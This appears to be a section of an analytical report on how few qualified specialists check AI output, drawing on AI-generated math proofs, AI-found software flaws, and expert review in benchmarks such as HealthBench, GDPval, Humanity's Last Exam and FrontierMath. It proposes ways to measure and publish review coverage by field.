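People who generate many proofs can leave most of the checking to others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, quoted by Signal Desk, says that mathematicians can read work that may be wrong, wait for someone else to read it, or wait for a formal proof. Waiting is often sensible for each individual. Someone will probably read a famous result anyway, but if the five people who understand a niche result all wait for one another, nobody will read it.

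Signal Desk criticises OpenAI for giving the hardest and least rewarded part of the work to people who hadn't asked for it. It would prefer fewer results at a time, formal proofs where feasible, and proper funding for the people who do the reading. Henry Cohn similarly warned that going through such proofs is unpleasant and earns little credit. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

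In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) finds that complaint absurd. He imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove his strange identities. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do new things with them, some of practical value. He also thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better. His argument that the results are valuable is convincing, but it depends on someone understanding them, so it also supports paying people to do that.

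Signal Desk reports that, by OpenAI's count, 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts had a formal proof of their main result, which leaves 419 without one. If a specialist needed five working days for each, reading them all would take about 2,100 days, or more than nine years of one person's work, and cost about $1 million at an assumed $500 a day. Leech and colleagues' highest estimate of the compute cost for the 372 results is about $370,000, not counting failed attempts. A developer that had to pay for both the compute and the review would have a reason to write its proofs more clearly and release fewer doubtful ones.

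OpenAI has said it will fund workshops. Neither workshops nor better pay will quickly add specialists to a field with too few, and specialists who depend on a developer's money might hesitate to reject its results.

Critics sometimes underestimate the case for releasing results in bulk. No company employs specialists in every area of mathematics, so holding back each result until its own staff had checked it could hide correct proofs for years. Cainelli and colleagues faced this problem on a small scale. They can't work through all of the AI's proposals themselves, so they consider it fair to give other mathematicians access, but they don't want to flood arXiv with badly written papers. They therefore propose sharing the documents with interested researchers, who could work through them and then publish and present what they had understood. Other mathematicians would wait for this before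 building on a result.

They also suggest that groups announce which results they plan to work on. This would prevent duplicated effort and show which results nobody had taken, information that OpenAI's release lacks. A funder could then offer money for the unclaimed results first.

Submitters can also reduce the work each review takes. Acuaviva and Acuaviva think referees shouldn't have to tidy up unclear AI arguments or find basic gaps that the authors could have found. They want authors to separate standard steps from new ones, give precise references, and state what a person has already verified. A referee could then go straight to the new steps.

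Having AI translate everything into Lean would not necessarily avoid the dispute, because somebody would still have to check that the definitions and statements were right. A mistaken definition could affect every later theorem that used it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) expect great benefits from a large, well-coordinated effort, but warn that a rushed one would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

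### Software flaws that wait for a fix

AI also finds flaws in software faster than people can deal with them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software. Only about 4% of these flaws had been fixed.

The other 96% may include false alarms and reports that maintainers ignored, but also recent reports still waiting their turn and reports that need complicated, slow fixes. The figures alone don't distinguish these cases.

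Software flaws are often easier to confirm than mathematical proofs. If a report includes a file that makes a program crash, a generalist can open the file and see the crash. But deciding how dangerous the crash is and how to fix it without breaking something else requires the maintainer's knowledge. Many projects have only one or two people who can do this, so using AI to confirm flaws better may just move the backlog from checking reports to writing fixes.

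Suppose a maintainer has four hours a week, and each report takes two hours to assess and six to fix. Twenty valid reports arrive at once. If the maintainer assesses all of them first, nothing gets fixed for ten weeks. If they fix each flaw as soon as they have assessed it, the first fix is ready after two weeks and the last after forty. A quick ranking by danger would help the maintainer choose where to start, and a finder could save them more time by supplying a tested patch than by sending another report. Finders could also send only as many reports as a project can handle.

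The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, changed the incentives instead by ending payments for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wanted to remove the reason to send in poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. Like First Proof's penalty for wrong solutions, this makes careless submissions less attractive. But it also removes a reward for careful work, and that reward may matter most for tedious parts of the code that few people would examine for free.

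In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology stopped trying to analyse every new record in its National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity ratings and other details to public records of software flaws. The database still lists them all, but its staff give priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or considers critical.

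This is a reasonable way to protect the most widely used systems, but it could miss flaws in specialised software, such as a program that controls equipment in a few hundred laboratories. Such flaws may never reach the priority list, partly because nobody is looking for attacks on that software. A small random audit of the records not on the list would help to find them.

The argument for releasing results in bulk is much weaker for software flaws, because publishing the details of an unfixed flaw can help attackers, while publishing an unread proof mostly takes up readers' time. Finders therefore usually tell the maintainer privately first. A private report can't draw on a crowd of volunteers the way a public proof can, so the work falls to the few people who already know the code.

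## What AI developers disclose about specialist coverage

People who use an AI system can rarely find out how many specialists have judged its work in their field. The best published counts come from benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks list the experts who checked the questions or graded the answers, and some fields depend on very few of them.

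### Large totals and small specialties

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical answers, and 262 doctors worked on it. The grades that OpenAI released came from 186 of them, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed those grades. For *LiveClin* (2026), another medical benchmark, 239 doctors checked the questions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations.

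| Benchmark | Experts | Checks on each item | Thin coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, released grades | 186 doctors | Median of two grades | 44 of 29,511 cases in vascular surgery |
| LiveClin | 239 doctors | One doctor labels, another inspects | Three doctors each in endocrinology and oncology |
| GDPval | At least five per occupation | At least three reviews, five on average | Perhaps only five people in an occupation |

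A HealthBench case is one AI response judged against one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas had an AI model sort the conversations into 26 specialties. Family medicine had 6,011 cases and vascular surgery had 44. The average conversation supplies about eight cases, so the 44 probably come from five or six conversations. Doctors disagreed on 32% of the vascular surgery cases, the highest rate of any specialty, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be 20% or 47%.

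The released grades also identify doctors only by anonymous numbers, so they don't show whether a vascular surgeon judged any of these cases. Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor graded most often. They found no sign that doctors disagreed less within their guessed specialty, but they warn that the guesses were too rough for a good test.

LiveClin lists its doctors by specialty, with 63 in general internal medicine and geriatrics but only three in oncology. If the doctor who labels a question and the one who inspects it must both be oncologists, one absence leaves two doctors to check all of each other's work.

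A reviewer outside their field may also fill in the form without really judging the output. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three doctors compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. The gastroenterologist among them marked 22 scenarios "comparable", mostly outside that specialty. Anyone counting reviews would record three opinions for every scenario, although more than half had only two definite ones. Reviewers need a way to say that an output is outside their field, and the published count should exclude those reviews.

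### What a second or third opinion adds

HealthBench's doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. When two doctors split, a third could break the tie, which would add at most about 6,600 grades, or 11% of the number already collected. Predicting disputes in advance would save more of the doctors' time, but Borgohain and Mariathas found this very hard. Their best model ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

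The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better questions might therefore prevent some disputes and save some specialist time, but missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so most disagreements would remain.

GDPval uses its reviewers more sparingly than most projects. A generalist first confirms that a task meets the project's requirements. Someone from the occupation then checks that it is realistic and possible, and another expert works with the task's writer until it meets the standard. But most of these reviewers came from the same pool as the task writers, so in an occupation with five people in that pool, each writer has only four colleagues who could check a task.

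Besides the experts who reviewed the tasks, OpenAI recruited others to grade AI systems' work on 220 of those tasks, five per occupation. Each system did every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a human professional's work. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, so one comparison for each of the 220 tasks would take about 400 hours.

Even this much work reveals little about a single occupation. Suppose an AI system either wins or loses each task, and would win half of all the tasks in each occupation. It would win all five or lose all five about 6% of the time, so nearly three of the 44 occupations would be expected to show all wins or all losses by chance. Rare catastrophic outputs are even harder to detect. Experts rated as catastrophic about 3% of the outputs on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, a category that includes wrong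 diagnoses. If 2% of an occupation's outputs were that bad, a sample of fifteen independent outputs would include none of them about 74% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader, though they don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader was based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts when grading the work of the company's more capable models.

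### Languages

Language requirements further reduce the number of qualified reviewers. Someone who checks a medical answer in Greenlandic has to know both the medicine and the language. Suppose a project has 200 doctors, of whom 5% read a particular language and 2% specialise in kidney disease. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of doctors with both qualifications is 0.2. The project could truthfully list ten doctors who read the language and four kidney specialists without having anyone who is both.

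Translation would let a kidney specialist read the answer, but a fluent translation can hide a mistake in the original, such as the wrong word for a dose. A bilingual generalist could compare the two versions while the specialist judges the medicine. Developers would therefore have to publish reviews broken down by both field and language, and a benchmark in one language can't replace them. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, covers more than a hundred subjects but required contributors to write in English.

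### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is also a well-documented case of reviews that failed to close a coverage gap. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built this benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions with nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the selection process. Contributors first tried each question on several AI systems, and it generally went forward only if the systems failed to answer it correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees then picked submissions in their own fields, and each submission received one to three reviews. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions.

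Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam checked whether each question met the guidelines, but they didn't have to verify the whole solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own experts and software. It concluded that published evidence directly conflicted with 29% of the official answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

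One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that some chemists doubt it is noble. A chemist given an hour to review the question would probably have raised the same objections.

FutureHouse attributes the wrong answers to the incentive to stump AI systems, and simple arithmetic supports this. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the test by appearing to stump the AI systems. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and 5%, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer. An AI system that answered one of these correctly would be marked wrong, so nearly all 3,500 would pass and make up 27% of the 13,000. The true starting error rate is unknown, but any filter that keeps cases where AI disagrees with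 the answer key will collect errors in the key. Specialists therefore need to check these cases more carefully than a random sample.

The benchmark's developers responded with results from their own audits. Before release, students from leading US universities fully solved two samples of 200 questions, and after corrections the estimated rate of expert disagreement was 15.4%. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions estimated the rate at about 18%. It would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

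The authors argue that one dissenter isn't enough to judge an answer wrong. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer. Some questions also rest on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily look up. These are good reasons to let a question's author respond, and they make 29% look somewhat high. But 18% is also a serious error rate. If all of those official answers were wrong, an AI system that answered every question correctly would score only 82%.

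The organisers could have afforded better checking. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a 109-minute review costs $86. At that rate, reviewing each of the 2,500 questions once would have cost $215,000. Experts would probably charge more, but the organisers had a $500,000 prize pool for question writers. They have since paid for reports of errors and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting.

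### What a skilled outsider can judge

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, provides an approximate test of whether a clever generalist with a search engine could do a scarce specialist's checking. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues found that experts with PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly with unrestricted web access. LabIndex gives the experts' score as 74%, discounting mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards.

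Each question had four options, so guessing would get 25%. After a standard correction for guessing, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders 12%, so web access clearly didn't bring these outsiders up to the specialists' level on hard questions. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because these were meant to be ones a web search wouldn't solve. Checking also differs from answering, since someone may notice a flaw in an argument without being able to produce a better one.

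Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices who could use AI were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. However, the AI systems often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the novices may have contributed little. A novice reviewer who accepts whatever the AI system produces adds no independent check.

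Studies of people judging answers with AI help are less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they heard two AI systems argue opposite sides, while hearing a single AI adviser made no clear difference. A reviewer who is wrong 42% of the time still can't replace a specialist. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that structured AI help made people no more accurate than consulting a strong AI system. Both of its experiments used simple forms of help and questions with two possible answers, so better methods may exist.

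AI systems now outscore specialists on questions like these. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA's hardest 198 questions, while LabIndex lists experts at 81.3%. If the two made mistakes independently, the AI system would be correct in about six out of seven cases where only one of them was right. A specialist's verdict of "wrong" without an explanation would therefore be weak evidence on a short factual question, which is another reason to ask specialists to identify the specific error.

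### A program first, then a mathematician

The research group Epoch AI uses checking programs to reduce the specialist time needed for unsolved mathematics. Its *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of open problems, launched in July 2026, in which each problem has its own checking program. If a problem asks for an object with certain properties, the program tests whether the AI system's answer has them. When a program accepts an answer, Epoch AI notes this on the problem's page but counts the answer in the headline chart only after a mathematician confirms it.

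Mathematicians read only the few answers that pass a program's checks. Their confirmation matters because some programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of a full proof. For example, a program might check that an AI system can factor certain huge numbers quickly. Experts believe this would require a general breakthrough, but passing the check doesn't prove there was one.

This procedure can't catch the opposite mistake, where a program rejects a correct solution, because no mathematician sees the rejected answers. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". Epoch AI tests its programs on variants of the problems with known solutions, which gives some idea of how often they reject correct answers. It would also be useful for a mathematician to read a few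 rejected answers chosen at random.

In Adamczewski's own benchmark of 492 unsolved conjectures about number sequences, two checking programs that both work with Lean disagreed on seven of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions. The first program accepted 147 solutions. The second rejected five of these, because of a defect in how the conjectures had been written in Lean, and accepted two that the first had rejected after running out of computing resources. The total changed only from 147 to 144. Running a second program and sending a specialist only the disagreements would be a safeguard that takes little extra work.

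Epoch AI's method works only where a computer can check an answer much more easily than anyone can find it, so its benchmark leans towards combinatorics and number theory. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so the method frees specialist time mainly in fields where answers are already easy to check.

### The missing comparison

Measuring a coverage gap requires knowing how much people use an AI system in a field and how many of its outputs in that field a specialist has reviewed. The benchmarks include parts of the second figure, but for test questions rather than the answers people rely on. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an estimate that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. Without a breakdown by specialty, nobody can compare that with the 44 cases in vascular surgery. There is also no public count of how many of OpenAI's October manuscripts a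 specialist has read.

Counting use by field is feasible. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) sorted 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot into ten subjects. Mathematics and logic made up 5% of them, and business and finance made up 16%. In Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics supplies 41% of the questions, and business isn't one of the eight main categories. The Copilot sample may not represent all use, but it suggests that the subjects experts focus on can differ considerably from those people ask about. The same study used GPT-4 to rate users' expertise and classed 64% as novices and under 2% as experts, so most users probably couldn't have caught a subtle error.

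Suppose a developer announces that 21 specialists reviewed 204 medical answers. That total could include 20 cardiologists who reviewed 200 of 40,000 answers about the heart, and one vascular surgeon who reviewed four of 4,000 answers about vascular surgery. Cardiology has five reviews per 1,000 answers and vascular surgery has one. The share of answers reviewed matters for catching errors, but an estimate of the error rate depends more on how many randomly chosen answers are reviewed, and four would reveal almost nothing about the rate in vascular surgery.

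A developer could publish a table listing, for each field, the number of answers, specialist reviews, reviews of randomly selected answers, and reviewers. It might hesitate because small numbers would draw attention to its weak areas, or because listing a single reviewer for a field could reveal who that person is. Reporting "fewer than five" reviewers would protect that person's identity and still warn users that very few specialists had checked the answers.
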